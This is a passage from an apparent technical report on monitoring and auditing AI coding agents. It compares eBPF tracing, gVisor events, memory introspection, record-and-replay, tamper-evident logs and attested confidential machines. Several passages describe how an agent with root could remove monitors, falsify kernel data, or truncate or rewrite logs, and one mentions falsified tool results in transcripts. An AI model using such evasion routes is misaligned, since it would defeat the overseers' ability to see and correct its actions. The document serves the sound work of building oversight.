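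Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running each task three times. AgentSight made exploring a code repository 3.4% slower, writing code 4.9% slower and compiling 0.4% slower, an average of 2.9%. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran similar tasks five times each and found that AgentSight slowed them by 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%. The model may take a different number of steps on each run, so these small samples support only an estimate of a few per cent.

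AgentSight follows only the agent's process and its descendants. It doesn't record a script that the agent schedules for the next morning, because the operating system's scheduler starts that script. AgentLoupe, Bao and colleagues' system, labels each prompt to the model and attaches the label to the processes, files and network connections that the agent uses. A process that later opens a labelled file also receives the label. AgentLoupe slowed the three tasks by between 4.5% and 8.0%. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often labels spread to unrelated work or fail to spread when they should. An investigator who wants to attribute an action to a particular prompt needs those error rates more than the overhead figure.

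In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) pass a similar label between processes and files without reading the model's traffic. This added 0.2 to 3.5% overhead on an artificial workload of starting processes and handling files. They acknowledge that Agent-Warden misses data that a program accesses by mapping a file into its memory, and that it loses a file's label when the kernel drops the file's in-memory entry.

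*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) takes a more cautious approach, linking a command to a process only when exactly one recorded process fits. The paper's tests showed that the link can still be wrong, because the recorder may have missed the real process and recorded one other that fits. The portable version of the recorder checks at intervals which processes are running, so it can miss short-lived ones. It also made three test workloads 62% to 409% slower, so it is a poor substitute for eBPF on Linux.

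A builder who controls the harness can avoid much of this guesswork by starting each tool call in its own control group, a Linux feature for grouping processes, and having the recorder log the group with every event. A background process normally stays in its group after the command returns, so the recorder could still match an upload ten minutes later to the right tool call. Labels remain useful for work started by the system's scheduler, because that work runs in a different group.

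If the agent can gain root on the machine where AgentSight's eBPF programs run, it could remove them. In that case, Zheng and colleagues' description of the points where AgentSight observes the agent as "tamper-proof boundaries" is too strong. Cui and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent has not gained control of the kernel. The agent should therefore run in a container without administrative rights over the host.

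### Events from gVisor and from a virtual machine's kernel

In a gVisor container, tracing on the host mostly records the Sentry's own calls, so the operator needs gVisor's probes. According to gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring*, these probes can report all system calls to a separate process outside the sandbox. pkg.go.dev's *seccheck* (2025), the documentation for this feature, lists 973 points in gVisor's code that can produce an event. An event for opening a file can include the file's path and the access requested. gVisor can also record a digest of each program as it starts, so an investigator can identify the program even if the agent later replaces it.

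The operator should turn these events on when creating the sandbox, because activity that occurs before they are on goes unrecorded. If the receiving process stops responding, gVisor retries a set number of times and then drops the event. More retries reduce the loss but can delay the agent's programs considerably. gVisor counts the events it drops, and the recorder should save this count regularly so that readers can distinguish a quiet period from one in which events were lost. Another setting lets the container start even when gVisor cannot reach the receiver, and an operator who needs a complete record should leave it off.

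Many older guides recommend Falco, an open-source security monitor, as the receiver. Falco's developers removed gVisor support in the release of 26 May 2026 because few people used it and gVisor's events lacked some of the information that Falco gets from its own drivers. A new installation therefore needs a different receiver.

Neither method can record the calls that programs in a full virtual machine make to the guest's kernel. Kata Containers' *Ant Group's Cloud Workload Protection Platform (Ant CWPP)* describes this problem for containers that run in small virtual machines. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, therefore uses host software to load eBPF programs into each guest's kernel.

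Hori and Kourai propose a similar method, TeleBPF, for cloud providers. They object that reading a customer's memory from outside gives the provider too much power and leaves the customer no control over the monitoring. With TeleBPF, the provider injects eBPF programs whose behaviour can be checked in advance, and the monitoring tools run outside the guest.

Both methods provide detailed events without a full monitoring tool in the guest. But the guest's kernel still runs the eBPF programs, so an agent with guest root can stop them or falsify what they report. An investigator should therefore treat these events as only as reliable as an in-guest log that leaves the guest quickly.

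### Reading the guest's memory

Introspection means reading and interpreting a running guest's memory and processor state from outside. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) lists three advantages that Garfinkel and Rosenblum originally claimed for it: the guest cannot modify the monitoring code, the monitor can inspect the guest's entire state, and it can intercept operations as the guest carries them out.

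To read data in the guest, the monitor first has to find where that data is in the host's memory. Programs in the guest use virtual addresses, which the guest kernel's page tables translate into what the guest treats as physical addresses. The hypervisor keeps a second set of tables that translates those into real locations in the host's memory. The monitor reads the processor register that holds the location of the guest's current page tables, works through both sets of tables, and maps the pages it needs into its own memory.

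The monitor has only the raw bytes of the guest's memory. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025) describes the semantic gap as the lack of the guest operating system's abstractions, such as processes and files, at the hypervisor level. The developer has to rebuild these abstractions from the raw memory.

Linux, for example, describes each process with a structure called task_struct. Its pid field holds a number that identifies the process, its comm field holds a short name, and other fields link it to the next and previous structures in a list. The monitor needs each field's offset in bytes from the start of the structure, which varies with the kernel's version and build options. An operator can get these offsets from the kernel's debugging information. The monitor then starts at the first structure, init_task, and follows the links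 until it returns to it, copying each process's number and name.

If the monitor finds the bytes 70 79 74 68 6f 6e 33 where comm should be, it can record a process named "python3". If it uses the wrong distance to comm, it may read part of another field and record nonsense or, worse, a plausible but wrong name. Even a correct reading is limited, because comm holds at most 15 characters and a process can change its own name. To find the script that python3 is running, the monitor has to follow further links to the command's arguments, which the process can also change because they are in its own memory.

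Developers traditionally write such rules by hand. *Bridging the Semantic Gap* instead applies machine learning, first to memory from the remote-login program OpenSSH and then to whole virtual machines. This might reduce the work of supporting many versions of a program, but a prediction about what bytes mean is weaker evidence than a field read from a known position.

### Stopping the guest at chosen events

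A monitor that reads the process list once a minute will miss a process that runs for ten seconds between reads. To catch events as they happen, the hypervisor can change memory permissions in its own page tables. For example, it can mark a page of guest memory as read-only. When the guest tries to write to that page, the processor pauses the guest and transfers control to the hypervisor. The monitor logs the attempt, and the hypervisor then allows or refuses the write. The guest can't change these permissions, even with root access.

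The smallest area that the hypervisor can usually protect in this way is a page of 4,096 bytes. If other data on the same page changes often, the guest will pause many times for writes that the monitor doesn't care about. Monitoring code is cheaper than monitoring busy data, because the kernel's code rarely changes. (The vocabulary is confusing here. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* calls monitoring in response to events "passive", while *RealmEye* (2026) calls it "active", so the two give opposite labels to a research system called Lares.)

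Garfinkel and Rosenblum's prototype, Livewire, used both approaches. It periodically compared what the guest reported, for example about its running processes, with what it found in memory, and flagged any mismatch. It could also write-protect the guest kernel's code and stop the guest when something tried to change it.

DRAKVUF is a current open-source tool for analysing malicious software. According to *RealmEye*, it builds on LibVMI, a library that offers the same introspection functions across several hypervisors. DRAKVUF runs on the Xen hypervisor and needs no software in the guest. It places breakpoints, which pause the guest, at chosen functions in the guest's kernel. If the guest reads memory containing a breakpoint, page permissions let the hypervisor return the original code. At each breakpoint, DRAKVUF can read the function's arguments and log a process starting or a file opening.

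For the sales chart, this could record the opening of customers.csv even if the file's contents were already in the guest's memory, which a disk recorder would miss. Each event pauses the guest, which is usually acceptable when an analyst runs a suspicious program for a few minutes. But a coding agent that compiles a large project may open many thousands of files, so a builder should limit the breakpoints to a few functions.

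### When the guest's data is false

Jain, Baig and colleagues (2014), in *SoK: Introspections on Trust and the Semantic Gap*, divided the semantic gap into two problems. The first is finding processes and files when the guest's kernel arranges its data as expected, an engineering problem they considered largely solved. The second is that the data may be false if an attacker controls the kernel, which they considered an open problem. They criticised most introspection tools for assuming a hostile guest kernel but still relying on its data structures.

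*RealmEye* describes two tools that save the developer from writing rules by hand. Virtuoso learns from training runs how to extract information, and VMST redirects the kernel's data accesses to reconstruct it. Both still depend on the monitored kernel arranging its data in the same way as a trustworthy one, and an agent with guest root can change that arrangement.

One partial answer in later tools is to compare structures that should agree. Linux keeps a queue of processes that are ready to run, separate from the list that a simple monitor reads, so a process in the queue but not in the list is suspicious. A monitor can also check the kernel's code before interpreting its data, by comparing digests of the code in memory with the expected ones. If the code is intact, it still uses the expected data layout, and an attacker can only change the data.

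A third source of information is the processor register that points to the page tables. It has to change when the processor switches between processes with separate memory, and the hypervisor can log every change. The log doesn't depend on the process list, so it can show that something was running even if the list omits it. However, it doesn't include process names, and code that runs inside an existing process may cause no additional changes.

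Introspection is therefore much better at confirming tampering than at ruling it out. A persistent mismatch between the queue and the list is hard to explain without tampering, but a clean scan may have missed a change it wasn't programmed to look for. An investigator should repeat the scan before drawing conclusions, because a monitor that doesn't pause the guest may read memory while the kernel is halfway through updating it.

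Google's Virtual Machine Threat Detection runs checks of this kind on customers' virtual machines. It scans each guest's memory from the hypervisor when the guest is created and every 30 minutes afterwards. According to Google Cloud, the scans don't pause the guest or use its processor time. The service looks for cryptocurrency miners by checking application names, processor use and patterns in memory. It looks for rootkits, programs that hide an attacker's presence in the kernel, by comparing the kernel's code and read-only data with expected digests. It also checks that system-call handlers point to expected code and looks for processes that are in the run queue but not in the process list.

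Rootkit detection works only for Linux guests, and the service cannot scan confidential virtual machines because the processor encrypts their memory. The service alerts only on known kinds of threat, so it cannot replace a record of the agent's actions. An agent could read and upload customers.csv with ordinary tools without triggering an alert. The scans are still useful alongside an in-guest log. If a scan at 14:00 finds nothing and the next, at 14:30, finds a changed kernel, an investigator should be especially careful with in-guest entries from that half hour, though earlier entries may also be unreliable.

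### Recording the inputs and running the guest again

ReVirt, which Dunlap and colleagues published in 2002, implemented the 2001 proposal to log only what a guest cannot repeat by itself. It starts from a copy of the guest's disk taken while the guest is switched off. During the run, the host logs whatever arrives from outside, such as network packets, keystrokes and clock readings. It doesn't need to log what the guest reads from its disk, because the replayed guest recreates the disk's contents.

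The host also has to log when each interrupt arrives. An interrupt makes the processor leave its current work to handle something else, such as a new packet. If it arrives one instruction earlier or later during the replay, the guest may behave differently from then on. ReVirt logged the address of the current instruction and the number of branches (jumps in the program) the processor had executed, because clock time isn't precise enough. Together these identify the exact point in the program's execution, even in a loop that executes the same instruction thousands of times.

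To replay the run, the host restores the disk, starts the guest and supplies each logged input at the same instruction as before. The guest then repeats every calculation, including any that an attacker's program performed. The host discards outgoing packets, so the replay does not repeat the upload on the real network. The replay also doesn't need the language model. If the harness is outside the guest, the model's commands are among the logged inputs that the host supplies.

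In the sales example, an investigator could now tell whether the script or the package caused the upload. They could pause the replay just before the upload, read the Python process's memory, and find which function had called the code that sent the data. The data would still be readable because it would not yet be encrypted.

In Dunlap and colleagues' tests, logging slowed the guest by up to 8%. Even without logging, the virtual machine slowed kernel-heavy workloads by 13 to 58%, although newer processors have features that reduce this slowdown. A single disk at the time could hold several months of logs. A coding agent's log would grow mainly with what the agent downloads, so downloading 5 GB of packages would add about 5 GB to the log unless the recorder stored the packages elsewhere.

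Replay works even if the agent takes over the guest kernel, because it reproduces the takeover. The investigator still has to bridge the semantic gap to interpret memory, but can start from a moment before the takeover, when the kernel's data was sound, and follow the changes from there. The method requires a trustworthy host and a complete log, since a missing input can make the replay diverge from the original run. The log and the disk copy contain every password and file the guest handled, so they need stricter protection than almost any other record.

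### Why several processors make replay difficult

A guest with one virtual processor runs its instructions in a single order, which only the logged inputs can change. If the guest has two, both may write to the same place in memory, and the result depends on which writes first. This happens constantly in a modern kernel, and the hypervisor doesn't normally observe it. Logging every memory access would make the guest far too slow.

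Dunlap and colleagues later extended ReVirt with page permissions. The hypervisor lets either one processor write to a page or several read it, and logs each change between these two modes. The replay repeats these changes in the same order. This works well when the processors rarely need the same pages, but the guest pauses constantly when they share data often.

Current tools mostly avoid the problem. QEMU can record and replay a whole virtual machine, but it has to simulate the processor in software and run virtual processors one at a time, which is much slower than using the hardware directly. The debugging tool rr records a group of Linux processes and runs only one of their threads at a time. Processes that do little in parallel run at close to normal speed, but programs designed for many processor cores slow down a lot. rr also depends on the kernel beneath it, so running it inside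 a virtual machine offers no protection against an agent with guest root.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Detail | Cost | Dependence on an honest guest kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBPF on a container's host | Processes, arguments, files and connections | About 0.4–8% in tests with Claude Code | None, because the container has no kernel of its own; depends on the host's kernel |
| gVisor's events | The same, with digests of programs as an option | Depends on the events chosen; a stalled receiver can delay programs | Depends on the Sentry |
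| Introspection at intervals | Processes and the kernel's state at one moment | Little or none for the guest | High for process lists, lower for checks of the kernel's code |
| Introspection at chosen events | Selected kernel functions and their arguments | A pause for each event, so high on a busy guest | High |
| Record and replay | Everything the guest did, though someone has to interpret it | Up to 8% for ReVirt's logging on one processor; often much more on several | None for the replay, some for interpreting memory |

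If the company with the coding agent uses containers, it gets the best value from eBPF or gVisor's events. If it uses a virtual machine, it can load eBPF programs into the guest's kernel, send the events out of the guest immediately, and periodically use introspection to check that the kernel is intact. Full replay is too slow for an agent that needs many processors to compile code.

A laboratory running a dangerous evaluation has more reason to accept that overhead. It could give the guest one virtual processor and record a small share of runs for replay, chosen at random so that the agent cannot predict which. The other runs would still have network and tool-call logs. If something unusual appeared in one of them, the laboratory could repeat the evaluation with full recording, but the model might not behave the same way again.

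## Protecting the stored record

An investigator may not read a log until weeks or months after the events it records. In that time, an agent that has taken over the host might alter the log, or an administrator might delete an embarrassing entry. Cryptography can reveal such changes afterwards, and suitable storage can prevent some of them.

### Hash chains

A hash function such as SHA-256 computes a digest, always 32 bytes long, from data of any length. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. In a hash chain, the recorder computes each digest from the new entry and the previous digest:

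hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is entry i, hᵢ is its digest, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end.

Suppose the record of the sales-chart run has four entries: the script started, it opened customers.csv, 2 MB went to the upload server, and the script ended. If someone changes entry 2 to name a harmless file, h₂ no longer matches. Correcting h₂ makes h₃ wrong, and so on through the last entry. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a logging program that works this way. Its verifier starts from a fixed value, recomputes every digest and reports the position of the first mismatch.

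But the formula contains no secret, so anyone who can write to the file can change entry 2 and recompute h₂, h₃ and h₄, and the verifier will accept the result. They can also delete entries 3 and 4, because a chain that stops early is still valid. The paper's claim that its chain reveals modification and deletion holds against an attacker who recomputes the digests only if the reader has an unaltered copy of the last digest from another source.

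### Keys that change after every entry

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that only someone with a secret key can compute. If the recorder adds a tag to each entry, an attacker who has only the file can't forge entries. An attacker who takes over the host gets the key as well. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, dealt with this by changing the key after every entry:

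zᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, hᵢ), then kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

Before the first entry, the recorder shares the starting key, k₀, with a separate trusted machine, which can compute all the later keys. The recorder erases each key, kᵢ, as soon as it has computed the next one, so an attacker who takes over after entry 1,000 finds only k₁₀₀₁. The attacker can write false entries from then on, but can't forge a tag for an earlier entry because nobody can run the hash function backwards to recover the earlier keys. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) formally defines this property, called forward security, and proves that certain constructions have it.

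Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry with a key derived from kᵢ, so the attacker can't read earlier entries either. The trusted machine can give an auditor the keys to selected entries without letting the auditor change those entries. This is useful for a log that may contain passwords.

The scheme works only if the recorder erases its old keys. If the recorder runs in a virtual machine, a snapshot of that machine's memory may preserve an old key, and anyone who finds it can compute every later key. A builder should therefore keep the recorder out of memory snapshots.

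An attacker can still cut off the end of the log. Schneier and Kelsey expected the trusted machine to detect this when it next contacted the recorder. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, object that the trusted machine has no record of how many entries the log should contain. If the attacker deletes the last 200 of 1,000 entries, the remaining 800 still have valid tags.

The attacker can't continue the shortened log, though, because entry 801 needs a key that no longer exists. If the recorder normally writes a short "still running" entry every few seconds, a log that stopped an hour ago is suspicious. Ma and Tsudik consider logging at a fixed rate wasteful, but on a host that is always on, the extra entries take up almost no space. A reader still can't learn from them what is missing, and an attacker could crash the host to make the gap look innocent.

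Ma and Tsudik also found that checking only the final tag isn't enough, even though that tag covers the whole chain. An attacker could change an old entry, recompute the later digests and create a valid final tag with the current key. The tags between the changed entry and the takeover would be wrong, but only a check of every tag would reveal this. Their alternative combines all the tags into one and erases the individual ones, so removing entries from the end invalidates the combined tag, but checking a single entry requires verifying the entire log.

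Software that protects logs can also contain implementation errors. The Linux system manager systemd can seal its logs with keys that change over time. OSV's *CVE-2023-31438* (2023) reported that an attacker could shorten a sealed log and resume sealing without causing an error in the integrity check. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2023-31439* (2023), an attacker could also change the contents of past entries undetected. The developers reportedly denied that either finding was a security vulnerability. Anyone relying on such a check should first test it by making these alterations to a copy of a log.

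Whoever holds the key k₀ can forge the whole log. This is acceptable when a company's security team holds the key and wants to guard against tampering by an agent, but the log doesn't protect a regulator from an operator who has k₀. Digital signatures let readers check entries without being able to create them, but the operator still controls the signing key from the start.

### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a hash chain against a trusted final digest, a reader needs data for every entry after it. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The recorder computes a digest of each entry, joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single digest, the root, remains:

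parent = H(left ‖ right)

In the four-entry log, the recorder can prove that entry 2 is in the tree by supplying the digest of entry 1 and the combined digest of entries 3 and 4. The reader hashes entry 2, combines the result with the digest of entry 1 and then with the combined digest of entries 3 and 4, and compares the final digest with the root.

Each level of the tree has half as many digests as the level below it, so proving that one record is among n entries takes about log₂ n digests. For a million entries, slightly fewer than 2²⁰, the proof needs 20 digests, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. It contains no other entries, so an auditor can check one action without seeing the rest of the customers' data.

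*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) extended the idea to logs that keep growing. If a regulator keeps Monday's root and receives a new one on Friday, the recorder can prove, again with a short list of digests, that Friday's tree contains all of Monday's entries unchanged and in the same order. In a log of 80 million events, the paper's prototype needed 3 KB to prove that one event was present, while a hash chain might need 800 MB. The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware did the signing.

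Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses trees of this kind. *Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014) points to Crosby and Wallach's design. *Right to History* (2026) applies the Certificate Transparency format to agents' actions. It puts a zero byte before each entry when hashing it, so that no one can pass off a digest inside the tree as an entry.

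A hash tree is no harder to rebuild than a hash chain, so it doesn't stop an attacker who can also replace the root. A dishonest recorder can also show different roots to different readers. Crosby and Wallach therefore assume that at least one auditor is honest and that auditors compare the roots they receive. They also assume that auditors keep demanding proofs, because tampering goes unnoticed if nobody asks for one.

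### Anchoring and the exposure window

To anchor a tree, the recorder regularly deposits the current root with an outside witness, which stores it with the time of receipt. The witness could be a regulator, a timestamping service or a public log. A reader later recomputes the root from the entries and compares it with the deposited one.

Schneier and Kelsey suggest a version that needs no outside service, in which machines regularly write one another's current digests into their own logs. A company with 20 hosts could do this at almost no cost, and an agent that took over one host could not rewrite that host's log without contradicting the digests stored on the others. An operator who controls all 20 hosts could still rewrite every log to match.

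Entries written since the last deposit remain exposed. If λ is the number of events per second and T is the number of seconds between deposits, the number of exposed entries, N, just before a deposit is:

N = λ × T

If an agent produces 5 events per second and deposits are made every minute, up to 300 entries are exposed. A takeover at a random moment would expose about 150 on average. Any delay before a deposit reaches the witness has to be added to T. A builder should also use the event rate during a burst, since an attack may well cause one.

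| Time between deposits | Exposed entries, one agent | Exposed entries, 1,000 agents | Deposits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 5 | 5,000 | 86,400 |
| 1 minute | 300 | 300,000 | 1,440 |
| 10 minutes | 3,000 | 3,000,000 | 144 |

A recorder can instead make a deposit after a fixed number of events. This limits how many entries are exposed but not for how long, so if an agent goes idle, its last few entries could stay exposed for hours. It is better to set both a time limit and an event limit, and make a deposit when either is reached. Changing keys over time also helps, because an attacker can then delete exposed entries but not rewrite those from before the takeover.

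### Waiting until the record is safe

Airlock closes the exposure window for new encrypted web connections by holding each one back until its record is safe. A recorder can hold back other actions in the same way, but the agent then has to wait for each confirmation.

If each confirmation took 20 milliseconds, an agent performing 5 actions per second would spend about a tenth of its time waiting. An outage at the storage service would stop the agents altogether. *Agent Flight Recorder* instead lets actions continue when the witness is unavailable, so the exposure grows until the connection returns.

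An entry stored before an action proves only that someone requested the action. The result needs a second entry, which has its own exposure window unless the recorder delays the agent's next step. It makes sense for the software company to delay actions that are hard to reverse, such as connecting to a new destination or deleting a branch, and to anchor the entries for everything else every few seconds.

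### Write-once storage and deletion rights

Since a deposited root can't restore a deleted entry, the entries also need protection. Schneier and Kelsey note that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that preventing it takes hardware that can't erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. Many current write-once products are ordinary disks with software that prevents files from being changed or deleted before a set date. Someone with full control of that software, or physical access to the disks, may be able to get around the restriction.

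Cloud providers offer similar locks. Before relying on one, an operator should find out whether a privileged account can remove the lock early and what happens to the files if someone closes the whole cloud account.

The storage should let the recorder only add entries, as the laboratory's separate log machine does. Anyone who can overwrite a file can in effect delete it, so the storage should keep every version. Only a different account should be able to delete files, preferably with two people approving each deletion. Separating the accounts gives no protection against an administrator who can reset the passwords of both.

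Permanent storage makes volume important. With 1,000 agents, 5 events per second from each and 512 bytes per event, the recorder writes:

1,000 × 5 × 512 = 2.56 million bytes per second

2.56 million × 86,400 seconds = about 221 GB per day

Keeping the entries for 90 days takes about 20 TB, not counting backup copies. A company that runs 1,000 agents can afford this, but if a rule accidentally logs too much, the extra entries will occupy locked storage until the retention date.

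Locked storage can also conflict with a duty to delete personal data. One solution is to encrypt the entries and destroy the key when the data must be deleted. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, each event's key is derived from a key shared by the whole batch, so anyone with the batch key can derive an event's key again after it is destroyed. In Crosby and Wallach's alternative, the log server deletes old events under agreed rules and proves that it deleted no others.

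| Defence | Formula or rule | Attack it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ) | Recomputing the chain or cutting off its end |
| Changing keys | zᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, hᵢ), kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ) | Cutting off the end; forgery by anyone who holds k₀ |
| Merkle tree | parent = H(left ‖ right) | Rebuilding the tree or showing readers different roots |
| Anchoring | N = λ × T exposed entries | Changing exposed entries; deleting any entry that has no other copy |
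| Write-once storage | No changes before a set date | Taking over the storage itself or stopping entries from reaching it |

### Where the 48 microseconds and 512 bytes come from

Measurements in *Agent Flight Recorder* (September 2026) show that hash-chained logs of agents' actions took a total of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. The paper's abstract describes both figures as additions, as do Shah and Kathrotia (2026), who cite it in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

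| What the recorder does | Typical (median) time | Time that 99% of events stay within | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes plain text entries | 20.3 microseconds | 30.7 microseconds | 272 |
| Writes structured entries with a hash chain | 48.2 microseconds | 76.8 microseconds | 477 |
| Adds a Merkle tree for every 100 events | 48.8 microseconds | 4.1 milliseconds | 512 |
| Also prepares each root for deposit | 47.6 microseconds | 30 milliseconds | 512 |

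Compared with plain text, the full system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes on artificial events, and about 14 microseconds on 38 real events from a coding agent. None of these differences is noticeable for an agent that waits seconds for its model.

The total is the right figure for planning storage, so the estimate of 221 GB is still correct. Entries from Shah and Kathrotia's own recorder averaged 524 bytes, which supports the estimate. But Shah and Kathrotia keep long content, such as full transcripts, in a separate store. A company that wants to keep the complete output of every command will need much more space.

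On a busy recorder, the slowest events matter more than the median. Completing a batch took about 30 milliseconds. At 5,000 events per second, a recorder using batches of 100 would have to complete 50 batches per second, which is about 1.5 seconds of work every second. Doing this work in the background would keep the agents from waiting, but one process still couldn't keep up. Larger batches would solve this but leave more entries exposed.

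### Assessing *Agent Flight Recorder*

Each entry in *Agent Flight Recorder* links a proposed action to the policy check, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also identifies the data and code involved, and any agent that delegated the task. It deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. The recorder chains the entries, builds a Merkle tree for each batch, and links the batches:

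Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Here Mₜ is the root of batch t, and Rₜ is the digest that the recorder posts on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. If someone removes a whole batch, the next batch no longer matches its digest. The encrypted entries stay off the blockchain, and the operator can give an auditor the keys to individual entries.

The system was tested by editing, deleting and reordering entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone detected every reordering and 90% of the edits and deletions, missing only changes to the last entry. Adding the Merkle tree raised detection to 100%.

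A chain can reveal 90% of edits only if the attacker leaves the later digests unchanged. An attacker who recomputed them would have escaped detection wherever the edit was made, and could also have rebuilt the tree if its roots were stored on the same host. The tests show that the verifier works, but not that it would detect a competent attacker if no copy of the roots were kept outside the host.

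The researchers also created a second version of the log's history, and only the version of the system with anchoring detected it, by comparing the new roots with those deposited earlier. Any honest witness that had kept the earlier roots would have allowed the same comparison. The researchers did not test a simpler witness, such as a timestamping service, so the experiment supports anchoring in general but not the use of a blockchain specifically.

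They argue for the blockchain because two organisations in a dispute may never have agreed on a witness. Anyone can read a public blockchain, and the deposits survive if the operator goes out of business. This is an advantage, but some prior agreement is still necessary. A reader has to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, which the operator publishes separately. Otherwise, the operator could anchor two histories and choose between them. Someone also has to watch for late deposits, and the operator still has to hand over the entries.

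Cost doesn't rule out a blockchain. The researchers estimate $2.30 per 100,000 events with a deposit every 100 events, based on measurements from a test network and assumed fees. At that rate, the 432 million events that 1,000 agents produce in a day would cost about $9,900. But the fee depends on the number of deposits, so one deposit per minute covering all the agents would cost about $3.30 per day on the same assumptions.

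The paper recommends simpler arrangements for internal audits and says they may be better where the parties have already agreed on an auditor. This is sound advice for both the software company and the laboratory. A regulator that wants to rely on the laboratory's record can store the roots on its own server, and a second, unrelated witness would protect the record if the first failed or was dishonest. A blockchain is worth considering when an operator can't predict who will dispute the record, or when no witness would be acceptable to everyone.

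### False and missing entries

All of these methods preserve entries whether they are true or false. If OpenAI had anchored each transcript entry within a millisecond in July 2026, the transcripts would still have contained the falsified tool results, along with proof that nobody had changed them. Schneier and Kelsey accept that a machine under an attacker's control will log whatever the attacker wants, and Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious program can insert garbage.

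The hash chain also preserves omissions. If a full buffer drops the entry for the upload of customers.csv before the recorder hashes it, the chain links the entries before and after it, and every proof still succeeds.

A builder can make some losses visible by numbering events where they first occur, before they enter any buffer, and by including the count of dropped events in the entries that the recorder hashes. Events that the recorder never observed have no number, so a builder needs a separate test with known actions to estimate how many it missed. Anyone who later finds a false entry should add a correction that refers to it and leave the original unchanged, since an edit would look like tampering.

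## Recording when the host is not trusted

Anchoring stops a host's operator from revising old entries, but the operator still chooses the software that writes new ones. A regulator who distrusts the operator therefore needs evidence that the recorder ran known software and that the host did not interfere with it. A confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects from the host, can supply much of that evidence. But the same protection applies when the operator is honest, so a recorder on the host can no longer observe most of what happens inside the guest.

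### How the processor keeps the host out

AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA all offer this protection. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD assumed a hostile hypervisor when it designed its version. An engine in the memory controller encrypts the guest's memory with a key the hypervisor never has, so a host that reads this memory gets only encrypted bytes.

Encryption alone would not stop the host from overwriting memory or swapping one page for another. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table of which guest owns each page and where in that guest's memory the page belongs. The processor checks the table and blocks the host from writing to the guest's private pages. When the guest pauses, the processor also saves the guest's registers in protected memory.

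Intel's design also gives each protected machine its own key, while Arm's relies on page tables instead. According to *00SEVen* (Schwarz and Rossow, 2024), a small piece of trusted firmware, the Realm Management Monitor, controls these tables in place of the host's hypervisor.

Under all three designs, the host still allocates memory and processor time, so it can slow the guest down or stop it. The host also normally runs the virtual network card and disk, so the guest has to copy outgoing data into memory it shares with the host.

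A host-side recorder can still log packets and disk requests, but it can no longer read the guest's memory or registers or insert monitoring code, so ordinary introspection is impossible. A reader who distrusts the host cannot rely on this log. For such a reader to accept a detailed record, the recorder has to run inside the protected virtual machine.

### Proving which software is running

Attestation gives an outside reader a signed statement of which software a protected machine started with. As the machine starts, the hardware or its firmware computes a digest, called a measurement, of the initial memory contents. The reader later sends a random number, and software in the machine requests a report that contains the measurement and this number. The platform signs the report. The random number shows that the report is new.

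The reader checks the signature against the processor maker's certificates. On AMD's processors, AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the key that signs reports, according to *SoK* (2025), a review of confidential machines in public clouds. The software can also add a short value of its own to the report. Adding the digest of a public key, for example, ties that key to the measured machine.

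A measurement is useful only if the reader knows which software produces it. A regulator could have someone review the recorder's source code, build it independently and compute the expected digest. Each update to the recorder changes the measurement, so the regulator has to approve every new version.

Even a correct measurement describes only how the machine started. Abdollahi and colleagues point out that attestation doesn't prove the software is still uncompromised or that the agent is honest. Attestation also covers only the machine that produced the report. An operator could run another copy of the agent on an unrecorded machine, unless the services the agent needs accept requests only from attested machines.

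### Veil: a protected log inside the agent's machine

SEV-SNP has four privilege levels within a single guest. Software at the highest level can restrict which pages the lower levels may read, write or execute, and a guest kernel at a lower level cannot lift those restrictions. Developers already use the highest level for services such as key management and kernel integrity protection, according to *PS-UIE* (2026).

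*Veil* (Ahmad, Ou and colleagues, 2023) uses these levels to protect an audit log. A small monitor runs at the highest level, the logging service one level below, and the ordinary operating system at the lowest. An agent with root in such a guest would control the operating system but not the monitor or the log.

Suppose the sales-chart script tries to open customers.csv in this machine. The kernel's audit system creates an entry, and a hook passes it to the logging service. The service appends the entry to a reserved area of memory that the operating system cannot reach. The kernel opens the file only after the entry is stored. OmniLog protects entries in a similar way on ordinary machines.

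Veil shares OmniLog's weakness, since an agent that takes over the guest's kernel can send false entries or none. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the entries from before the takeover are typically enough to work out how an attack began. That may satisfy someone investigating a break-in, but with an agent, investigators usually also want to know what it did afterwards.

To record each entry, the host's hypervisor must switch the processor to the logging service and back. One switch took 7,135 processor cycles on average, compared with about 1,100 for an ordinary exit from an unprotected virtual machine. Veil's log slowed five real programs by 1.4% to 18.7%, while the standard Linux audit system slowed them by 0.3% to 8.7%. Ahmad and colleagues changed the standard system to keep its entries in memory, as Veil does, so the standard system was probably faster in this test than in normal use.

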